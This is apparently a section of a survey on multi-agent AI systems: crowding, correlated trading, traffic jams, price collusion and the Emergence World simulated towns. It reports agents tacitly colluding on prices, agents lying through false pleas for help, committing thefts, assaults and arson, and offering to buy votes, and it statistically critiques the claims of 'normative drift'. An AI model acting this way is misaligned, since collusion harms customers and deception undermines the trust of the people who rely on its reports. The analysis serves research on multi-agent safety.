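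Researchers have mostly compared average results, but a host also needs to know whether mixed groups vary more from run to run. There are some signs that they do. In Huynh's game, the between-run variance of success was zero for groups of six Gemini agents. With one Qwen agent among them, it was 0.23 (0.37 × 0.63), close to the maximum of 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome. In El Kandoussi's chats, the 95 percent confidence interval for similarity was 0.48 to 0.65 in mixed groups and 0.80 to 0.89 in same-model groups. Both intervals come from 21 runs, so the wider one suggests that mixed groups varied almost twice as much between runs.

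## Simulated markets, queues and roads: how individual choices add up

A group of agents can be unstable even when each agent behaves steadily. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of 16 had one job and chose between two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A.

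Each of these choices was sensible, and a tester who had watched one such group could have predicted the rest. Yet the load on server A swung from 16 requests to none and back up to eight. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

### Why a larger population may not be steadier

Suppose n agents each decide how much of a share to buy or sell. Each decision has variance σ², and any two decisions have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average decision:

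Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 100 agents and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10 when ρ = 0, because the agents' errors mostly cancel. When ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307 and the standard deviation is 0.55. Raising the number of agents to 10,000 lowers the standard deviation to 0.01 when ρ = 0 but leaves it at 0.55 when ρ = 0.3, because adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that they do not share.

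Put another way, n agents with correlation ρ vary as much as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent agents, so 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68.

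Two copies of a model may sample their answers independently, but their choices are still correlated when a new headline or status report makes both more likely to sell.

### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choice from a very large range of options. In an early version of an experiment on building a game together, 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) "mvp-game-loop", so two of these agents picked at random would have had the same branch name at least 35 percent of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

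In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested access 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. This is an extreme form of the shared online service problem from the first section. Similarity between agents may not be the only cause, because once a few agents send requests this fast, the others have a reason to do the same to get their jobs accepted. Anthropic did not report a comparison with dissimilar agents.

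Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, so closing the private channel was not enough to restore competition. Unlike in the branch-name example, the sellers could see and respond to one another's choices.

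All the agents in these experiments ran on Claude models. Anthropic expects agents outside the experiments to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than humans would. The examples make this plausible, but most lack rates across repeated runs or a human comparison, so they don't show how large the difference between agents and humans is.

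### Spreading demand across two servers

The main experiment by Ezaki and colleagues separates what agents choose on average from how their choices are correlated. Nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left, and they could not see one another's choices. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report lagged by two rounds and still listed it as unavailable. Server A could take six of the jobs and server B two, so a perfectly coordinated group would finish eight.

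The researchers showed every agent a record of a recent successful request to A. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 24 groups per model. Agents on four of the models sent nearly all their requests to A, leaving B idle, and finished about six jobs per group. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 per group. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, groups would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

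Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. All nine agents in a group received the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | Requests to A, same number | Requests to A, different numbers | Jobs finished, same number | Jobs finished, different numbers |
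|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 160 of 216 | 158 of 216 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 142 of 216 | 144 of 216 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Agents chose A almost equally often across conditions, but groups whose agents saw different numbers finished about two more jobs because some agents chose A while others chose B in the same round. When all nine agents saw the same number, they tended to make the same choice. A tester who measured only how often agents chose A would have missed this difference.

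The remedy did not work for every model. Agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever the number, and those on GPT-6 Luna hardly changed their choices. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases when the prompt contained a number. A host with agents from several makers would therefore have to check that a method for spreading demand works on each model. Explicitly assigning agents to servers would be more reliable, provided the agents follow the assignment.

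Telling agents on Luna and Haiku that nine of them remained did not reduce crowding overall, and other information can cause crowding when everyone receives it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes simulated drivers who were told which of two roads was less crowded. With this tip alone, traffic settled close to an equilibrium, where no driver gains by switching. When every driver was also warned that others might follow the tip, too many avoided the recommended road, and the other stayed congested.

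The way the host presents shared information also affects whether agents synchronise, and the same format can synchronise one maker's agents but not another's. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), the same three researchers had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents always ended up in step when they read numerical summaries and never when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when the influence between agents was strong.

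Crowding did no harm when there was enough capacity or time. With six unfinished jobs instead of nine, or with one more round, groups that all chose A lost nothing. A host therefore needs to compare the likely demand on each server with that server's capacity, and cannot judge the danger from similarity alone.

In the queue experiment, Ezaki and colleagues used the measured probability of each choice to predict average output to within about 0.06 jobs in conditions where agents' choices varied. But those probabilities changed between rounds of data collection within the same month. Given the same prompt, without the success record, agents on Luna chose A 27 percent of the time in one round and 52 percent in another.

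### Traders who read the same news

Correlated trading can help or harm financial markets, depending on whether the information that traders share is correct. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) first measures how similarly seven models trade. Each model responded to 64 invented situations that varied in recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers estimated how much of each model's trading was a response to this gap and subtracted it, because buying underpriced shares and selling overpriced ones moves the price toward the true value. They then calculated the correlation between the remaining trading of each of the 21 pairs of models.

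The remaining parts of two models' trades were more strongly correlated when the models were more capable on general benchmarks. Capability and whether the models shared a maker together explained 47 or 58 percent of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the benchmark. The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more models could not reduce this variance below 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

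Sharing a maker had no statistically significant effect on the correlation. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more makers does not address the main cause of correlated failures, but they have little evidence for such a strong conclusion. They list eight models, two from each of four makers, and used seven in this test, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a maker. Each of those pairs also combined two different models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test therefore didn't measure the effect of replacing copies of one model with models from several makers, which is the choice many hosts face.

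The correlation between single trades is probably lower than these figures suggest, because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per situation before comparing models, which removed much of the within-agent variance. Greater correlation does not necessarily mean greater risk either. The variance that remains in a large population is ρσ², so if more capable models make smaller errors, σ² may fall by a larger factor than ρ rises. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this but do not show how σ² changes with capability.

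They then simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders received a noisy estimate of this value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (the least capable model), 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more strongly on it.

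The result reversed when all the traders read the same false commentary. In every round, eight comments stated that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told traders to use a lower one. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The proportion of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent under neutral commentary to between 42 and 68 percent, depending on the model.

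Correlated trading therefore reduced risk when the shared information was accurate and increased it when the information was false. However, the comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Ross and colleagues also did not test giving the false comments to only some traders, or giving each trader different false comments. Either test would have shown how much of the damage came from correlation and how much from the traders being wrong.

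Evidence on whether AI traders herd more than humans is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their context. None of the studies it reviews applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in a live market.

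Central banks have begun to study the problem. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reports that the bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they all respond to similar prompts in the same way. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare AI portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. BIS also plans to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The launch documents describe a prototype and a forthcoming report, but include no results.

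### Small differences that build up on a road

Agents can also destabilise a system by behaving differently from one another. In Qi and Guan's ring-road experiment, the model GLM-4-Flash drove 22 cars around a 230-metre track. Every half second, each agent read its speed, its distance from the car ahead and the recent history of both, then chose how much to speed up or slow down. Separate safety software prevented collisions.

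All the cars began at the same speed and spacing. Within half a second, the agents' target speeds had a standard deviation of about 0.06 metres per second. Later, the cars' actual speeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 metres per second, about 35 times as much. When conventional driving software controlled every car, the standard deviation stayed below 0.001.

Qi and Guan propose that the jam develops in three steps. First, small differences in speed shrink some of the gaps between cars. When a gap becomes too short, the safety software brakes hard. The car behind then has to brake too, and a wave of braking travels backward around the ring. In one example, two of three agents in nearly the same situation slowed by 0.1 metres per second, while the third sped up by 0.5. In about 18 percent of decision rounds, at least one agent chose to speed up while another in a similar situation chose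 to slow down.

Here the formula for averages does not ensure that the agents' errors will cancel, even if they are unrelated. Independent errors can cancel in a market because the price responds to the total of all trades. But a driver responds to the car directly ahead, so a slow car cannot offset a fast one on the other side of the ring.

Randomness alone did not reproduce the jam. Adding random jolts to conventional cars produced a standard deviation of only 0.16, or 0.37 when each jolt resembled the previous one. Lowering the model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced the agents' standard deviation only from 2.12 to 1.97. Qi and Guan conclude that the way agents respond to nearby traffic amplifies their small initial differences. But the conventional cars damped disturbances very well, so these tests do not separate the effect of noisy driving from the effect of a weaker ability to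 recover from noise. Qi and Guan also did not run the most direct test, in which all the agents share one target speed.

The model controlled a varying number of the 22 cars, and conventional software drove the rest. With four AI drivers, traffic jammed in 3 of 10 runs. With five, it jammed in 6 of 11, and with six, in all 10. The outcome is thus least predictable near the tipping point, where identical setups can end in free traffic or a jam. When the track was less crowded, it took more AI drivers to cause a jam, about 9 among 18 cars and 11 among 14. With 10 cars, no jam formed even when the model drove all of them.

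### When a mix of makers should help

One can extend the formula for averages to mixed populations. Ross and colleagues divide the part of behaviour that does not correct errors into three components: one shared by agents in the same model family, one shared by all agents in the same environment, and one unique to each agent. Call their variances a, s and u. For n agents divided equally among m unrelated families, the variance of the average is

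Var(average) = s + a/m + u/n

If a = 0.2, s = 0.1 and u = 0.7 in the earlier example of 100 agents with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation with one family is 0.55, as before. With four families, it falls to 0.40. Even if every agent came from a different family, it would be 0.33, because mixing families doesn't reduce the shared component s. If false news that reaches everyone raises s from 0.1 to 1, going from one family to four lowers the standard deviation only from 1.10 to 1.03.

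The calculation assumes that different makers' models err independently. If they err in the same direction, as with the cooperative types in the previous section, mixing them removes less of the error. The calculation also assumes that agents do not change their behaviour in response to the mix, but sellers in a market usually do.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets that mixed different models. In each market, four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The sellers ran on four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model. Markets had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model, and each combination was run 20 times. A profit index was 0 when sellers earned as much as under normal competition and 1 when they earned as much as a monopoly. A market counted as settled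 if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 rounds. The table compares each mixed market with the average of its models' same-model markets.

| Mixed market | Profit index, same-model average | Profit index, mixed | Settled runs of 20, same-model average | Settled runs of 20, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 16.5 | 14 |
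| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16.5 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 9.5 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 7 | 2 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 13 | 5 |

Markets with only GPT sellers never settled, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep nearly every mixed market from settling. Markets that combined any of the other three models settled about as often as their same-model results would suggest. A host could have predicted this from the same-model markets, but only by looking for the least stable model instead of averaging the results.

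Profits were harder to predict. They tended to be above average in two-model mixtures that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, and below average in most others. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for testing seven mixtures. A low index can also accompany high prices, as in all-GPT markets, where prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

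Mixing agents from different makers did reduce one shared mistake, overpricing. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. In 4 of 20 all-Gemini markets, prices also settled at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. Only one market in 20 was overpriced when two of the four sellers were Claude agents, which always opened at 2.50, and none was overpriced when two were DeepSeek agents.

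Lee found no significant difference in profits between mixed and same-model markets overall. By contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that sellers were less able to keep prices high when they differed in patience, access to data or model size. But sellers from different makers may be similar in all three respects.

Using a more diverse mix of models can also make crowding worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) had agents repeatedly decide whether to request a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. When the resource was scarce, greater model diversity increased overload. Making choices less correlated does little to prevent overload if the added models request the resource too often.

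Of the main experiments in this section, only Lee's and this last one varied the mix of models. Anthropic used only Claude models, and Ezaki and colleagues tested each model separately in the queue. Ross and colleagues compared models from different makers but put only one in each market. Qi and Guan mixed AI drivers with conventional software.

The case for mixing makers is therefore strongest where many small choices add up and the models' errors differ, as with requests to several servers. It is weak where all the agents read the same false information, and weaker still where a few unstable participants can disrupt everyone. On the densest ring road, replacing half of the AI drivers with another maker's model would still leave 11 of the original drivers, about twice the number needed to cause a jam. To prevent one, the new drivers would have to damp the disturbances rather than just drive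 differently.

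## Simulated societies that run for days

In the games and markets above, agents faced the same kind of decision repeatedly. Longer simulations let agents decide how to spend their time, so one event can lead to others that nobody planned. Two early examples were Stanford's Smallville (2023), which covered up to seven simulated days, and Altera's Project Sid (2024), which ran for four hours in the video game Minecraft. Each used models from a single maker. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns for 15 days each, including one whose agents used models from four makers.

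### How the towns work

Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses, created the towns. Each has ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The clock and weather follow New York City, and agents can read live news. The agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as moving around, sending messages, writing blog posts and running code. Many tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Each agent also keeps a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, all of which last for the whole run.

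Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits. They can propose amending the constitution, removing an agent or creating a new one, and a proposal passes if at least 70 percent of agents support it.

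Agents also had tools for punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. The tool descriptions labelled these acts illegal, but nothing in the town enforced the rules. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note in *Guardrails Between Agents* that agents could report a crime at the police station but that reports had no effect.

The instructions on violence were also inconsistent. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, one of an agent's four needs, but also described violence as criminal. The profile of Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and named physical confrontation as one method. The crime counts therefore show how each model handled conflicting instructions, but don't show whether it would commit crimes unprompted.

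All five towns had the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth had two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The table gives the results of one run per town. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's launch post, *Emergence World*, and most of the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Verified deceptions |
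|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Many votes, about 55% in favour | 12 |

The crimes and deaths in the Grok town were probably largely unrelated. Grok's 180 crimes and its extinction appear together in the headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, which could suggest that the agents killed one another. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the released logs and concluded that the agents appear to have run out of energy, some while they still had credits to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents also neglected to keep themselves alive, though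 they committed almost no crime. Survival in these towns depended heavily on whether agents remembered to recharge.

The 98 percent approval rate in the Claude town slightly overstates how much the agents agreed. The software counted the proposer as a supporter and passed a proposal as soon as six others voted for it, so opposition among the remaining three could go unrecorded. Still, if the agents had often disagreed, they would have cast more opposing votes before proposals passed. The agents adopted twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable.

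### No crimes and the most lies

To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action and flag possible deception. They checked the flags against records of credits, votes and proposals, and confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town. Some of the rejected flags concerned agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

The most common lie was a false plea for help. An agent told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when the records showed that it had credits. The Claude town had 18 verified cases, more than any other town, although its agents committed no crimes. The researchers left out of the total another 11 flags from two experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react.

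The counts overstate the Claude town's lead in deception. A plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and all 29 of the town's flags came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also lived longer than most. They produced 18 cases in 150 agent-days, while the Grok agents produced 4 in at most 50, so the daily rates were similar. The Gemini agents lived as long as the Claude agents and had only 5 verified cases, but the model that looked for lies is also a Gemini model, and the researchers warn that it may have missed some.

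Still, a host that counted only punches, thefts and fires would have rated the Claude town perfectly safe. Software can automatically count acts that agents perform through a dedicated tool, but a model's record on those acts did not predict its record of lying in ordinary messages.

Agents offered corrupt deals far more often than they completed them, so anyone judging by their text alone would have overestimated the corruption. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes.

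### Who committed the crimes in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues break down the mixed town's violations by agent.

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
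| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 percent. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Their best evidence is Kade, whose rate was 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6 percent when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. But Flora's rate was 13 times Anchor's although both ran on Gemini, so the model alone does not explain the differences either.

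Akkil and colleagues' total of 237 crimes conflicts with press reports. heise's *Research simulation* gives the mixed town more than 350 crimes, in line with the 352 in Emergence AI's launch post. Neither the post nor the paper explains the gap. The two totals may count different acts. The project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in its crime measure, while Akkil and colleagues define crimes as punches, thefts and fires. However, their total seems to include at least one intimidation, by Kade. Their paper also gives two figures for Flora's fires, 28 and 56. The split between agents is probably more reliable than either total, because two agents account for such a large share of the crimes.

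### Comparing the mixed town with the average

The launch post describes the mixed town's results as intermediate and suggests that mixing models may partly restrain escalation. As with the games, one can test this by comparing the mixed group with a weighted average of the single-model groups. If every agent had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town, the mixed town would have had

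(3 × 683 + 3 × 183 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 10 ≈ 260 crimes.

It had 352 on the same count, about a third more. An outcome can lie between those of the best and worst single-model towns and still be worse than their average.

The mixed town's excess came late. The model used to detect lies also flagged hostile acts and recorded their dates. Its raw counts are too high because they include failed attempts and diary entries that mentioned a crime, but they show roughly when trouble occurred. The table compares the mixed town's running total with the weighted average of the other towns, calculated as above.

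| By the end of | Weighted average of single-model towns | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March (first day) | 20 | 5 |
| 1 April | 138 | 47 |
| 4 April | 204 | 127 |
| 8 April | 295 | 410 |
| 14 April (last day) | 440 | 600 |

For ten days, the mixed town had fewer flags than the average. It then gained 162 on 8 April alone, which put it above the average. Akkil and colleagues suggest that hosts could forecast how a town will turn out from its first week, because the five towns had clearly separated by then. But they did not test this on new runs, and a host who compared the mixed town with the average after a week would have expected it to end up safer than it did.

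The mixed town also did well in some respects. Its agents visited every building, published the most blog and noticeboard posts, and used the widest range of tools. At least three agents used 82 percent of the standard tools, compared with 77 percent in the Gemini town and 73 percent in the Claude town. This resembles the survival game, in which mixed teams achieved more on separate tasks but coordinated worse. But each town was run only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

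### Testing the claim of normative drift

Akkil and colleagues compared each model's violation rate per action in its own town and in the mixed town. The rate fell from 4.6 to 0.4 percent for Grok agents and from 5.3 to 4.2 percent for Gemini agents. It rose from 0.4 to 0.5 percent for GPT-5-mini agents and from zero to 0.04 percent for Claude agents. They call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The launch post goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

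The Claude figure supports this warning most, but it consists of three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three on the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

Kade retaliated against one agent, and could have done so without adopting a new standard of conduct. Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home, and Claude agents there might have responded the same way if someone had. An agent that reciprocates, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in two-player games, can change its behaviour without changing its disposition.

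Chance is also hard to rule out. The three violations formed a single episode, so the mixed town had one episode in 8,168 Claude actions. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents were about as active, the ten agents took about 18,000 actions in total, and the same rate would give an expected 2.2 episodes. The probability of seeing none would be e⁻²·², or about 11 percent. The absence of episodes in the Claude town is therefore only weak evidence that its agents were less likely to commit crimes than the Claude agents in the mixed town.

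The Claude pair could equally be an example of resistance to drift. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour that cited Kade's earlier work and made four predictions, each with a probability. It also built a brick monument to the dead. Neither agent started punching others or setting fires, although their neighbours had been doing so for days.

The drop among Grok agents is much larger. At the rate in the Grok town, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this if crimes are roughly independent. Akkil and colleagues think that the calmer majority restrained them, which is plausible, but there are two other explanations.

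One is the choice of roles. The Grok town's rate is an average over all ten roles, while the mixed town's Grok agents had only three, which did not include Anchor, Flora or Kade. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns, but Akkil and colleagues do not report one. Roles do not seem to explain all of the difference, because the logs show that Blackbox, which ran on Grok in both towns, started the first fight in the Grok town.

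The other explanation is that a feud takes two agents, and the mixed town had fewer Grok agents to feud with each other. Crimes in the Grok town came in chains, with a punch leading to another punch, then a theft, then a threat. Each Grok agent there had nine potential opponents on the same model, compared with two in the mixed town. If feuds arose only between Grok agents, in proportion to how many were present, the rate would fall from 4.6 percent to about 1 percent. The change in partners would still cause the fall, but without the Grok agents adopting other agents' norms.

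The timing also fits poorly with gradual learning. The mixed town had 5 flags on its first day, compared with 51 in the Grok town. Whatever kept the Grok agents calm seems to have worked from the start, before they had much chance to learn their neighbours' habits.

Deaths complicate the comparison further. Akkil and colleagues base their claim mainly on the shape of the mixed town's crime curve, which rose quickly and then levelled off. They suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. But the launch post reports that the curve levelled off when seven agents died. Both Claude agents appear to have been among the three survivors, so crime would have stopped growing even if no agent had changed its behaviour. Counting violations per action does not fully correct for this, because agents that die early miss the events that provoke others later.

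Another weakness of rates per action is that they fall whenever an agent does more of anything else. Kade took more than twice as many actions in the mixed town as in the Claude town. So although the Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, they may not have committed fewer crimes, and the mixed town's total suggests that they committed more.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles, as Guo and colleagues partly did in their river and orchard games. They could also replace one agent at a time and compare the same role in both towns. The experiments on the spread of cheating among coding agents give stronger evidence of normative drift, because the researcher randomly assigned what each agent saw.

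Akkil and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and present their findings as illustrations rather than causal claims. They chose inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the makers' best models would have cost too much to run for 15 days. According to the project's repository, a second season will use larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. As the earlier sections showed, a maker's models can differ greatly from one generation to the next, so the first season's ranking may not carry over.

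### The same rules, run again

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its overall character stayed the same while the numbers varied, but they published the numbers for only one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues give the best indication of how much such numbers can vary. Because the original software is not public, they built their own version, CoordX World, from the released prompts, roles, constitution and logs. It has 39 tools, while the original has more than 120. Each run lasts two or three simulated days, with energy and other time-based rules sped up fivefold.

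All the agents ran on a Grok model, because the Grok town had been the most violent for the short time it lasted. Even so, three runs with no enforcement had 0, 4 and 33 crimes. In a later study, five runs under identical rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes, with a mean and standard deviation of 52 each.

If crimes happened independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about the square root of the mean, or 7. The actual figure is seven times larger because one crime makes others more likely. The mixed town's 237 violations are therefore parts of a single history rather than 237 separate pieces of evidence about the models, and that history might have gone differently if Flora had not started setting fires.

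The variation can also be used to estimate how many runs a proper comparison would need. If one town's crime rate is half another's, and the standard deviation in each equals its mean, the standard formula gives about 40 runs of each town for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The gap between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town is large enough to be believable with far fewer runs, but the change in the Gemini agents' rate is not.

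Much of the variation in the town's crime total between runs came from one persona, Anchor. In the study with 2 to 123 crimes, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes across all conditions, or 90 percent. In the next study, it committed 86 percent. All ten agents ran on the same model, so the model's average tendency toward crime would have been a poor guide to any particular agent's behaviour.

Anchor ran on Gemini in the original mixed town and committed only 3 of the 237 violations there. The same profile produced a habitual offender on one model and a fairly peaceful agent on another. The comparison is imperfect because the two simulations had different rules and CoordX World used a later Grok model. But it suggests that a host should test combinations of model and persona, since the two may be dangerous only together.

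Changing the rewards had no clear effect on crime. In some runs, Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of influence, which removed part of the benefit of committing crimes. Crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. The researchers conclude that the agents followed their profiles more than their incentives.

CoordX World does not independently confirm the original results, because its designers adjusted it to resemble them. In the first trial runs, every agent ran out of energy and died, so the designers added paid work. They later increased the gains from crime until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. Most of these crimes were intimidation, the mildest kind available. The runs are still useful for measuring variation, because all runs in a condition had the same rules.

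The project was mainly a test of enforcement. Blocking crimes before they took effect worked as long as whoever ran the check was honest, but punishing agents afterwards did not stop the main offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the enforcement technology, so they have an interest in this result, although they fixed their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

These findings also bear on why agents in the original towns committed crimes. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the Emergence World researchers say the agents had ample time to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. Time may have mattered for Kade, who broke no rules for nine days. It explains less about the Grok town, where agents began punching and stealing on the first day, or about CoordX World, where a suitable profile was enough to produce dozens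 of crimes within three simulated days.

### Small changes to the design

A simulation's results can also depend on details that its designers consider unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should vary such details and claim no more than the results support. They ran each version of two simulations 30 times.

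One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with the same persona written as a paragraph, a list or a table. As with pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, the format had a large effect on pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, whose cooperation rates differed by up to about 77 percentage points. The largest gap was about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In a mixed population, the host's choice of prompt format can therefore determine which maker's agents look most cooperative. A change of layout could greatly change the Claude agents' behaviour without affecting the DeepSeek agents. Emergence World gave every agent the same prompt format, which is fair in one sense, but the differences between its towns may partly reflect how each model responds to that format.

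Agents cooperated more when the instructions described the choice in moral terms than when they described it in terms of game theory or risk, even though the payoffs were identical. By contrast, changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 percentage points.

The other simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate AI. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side. Having slightly more links between like-minded agents raised this share from 46 to 54 percent. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54 to 57 percent. How many past events agents remembered and how often they were active had no significant effect.

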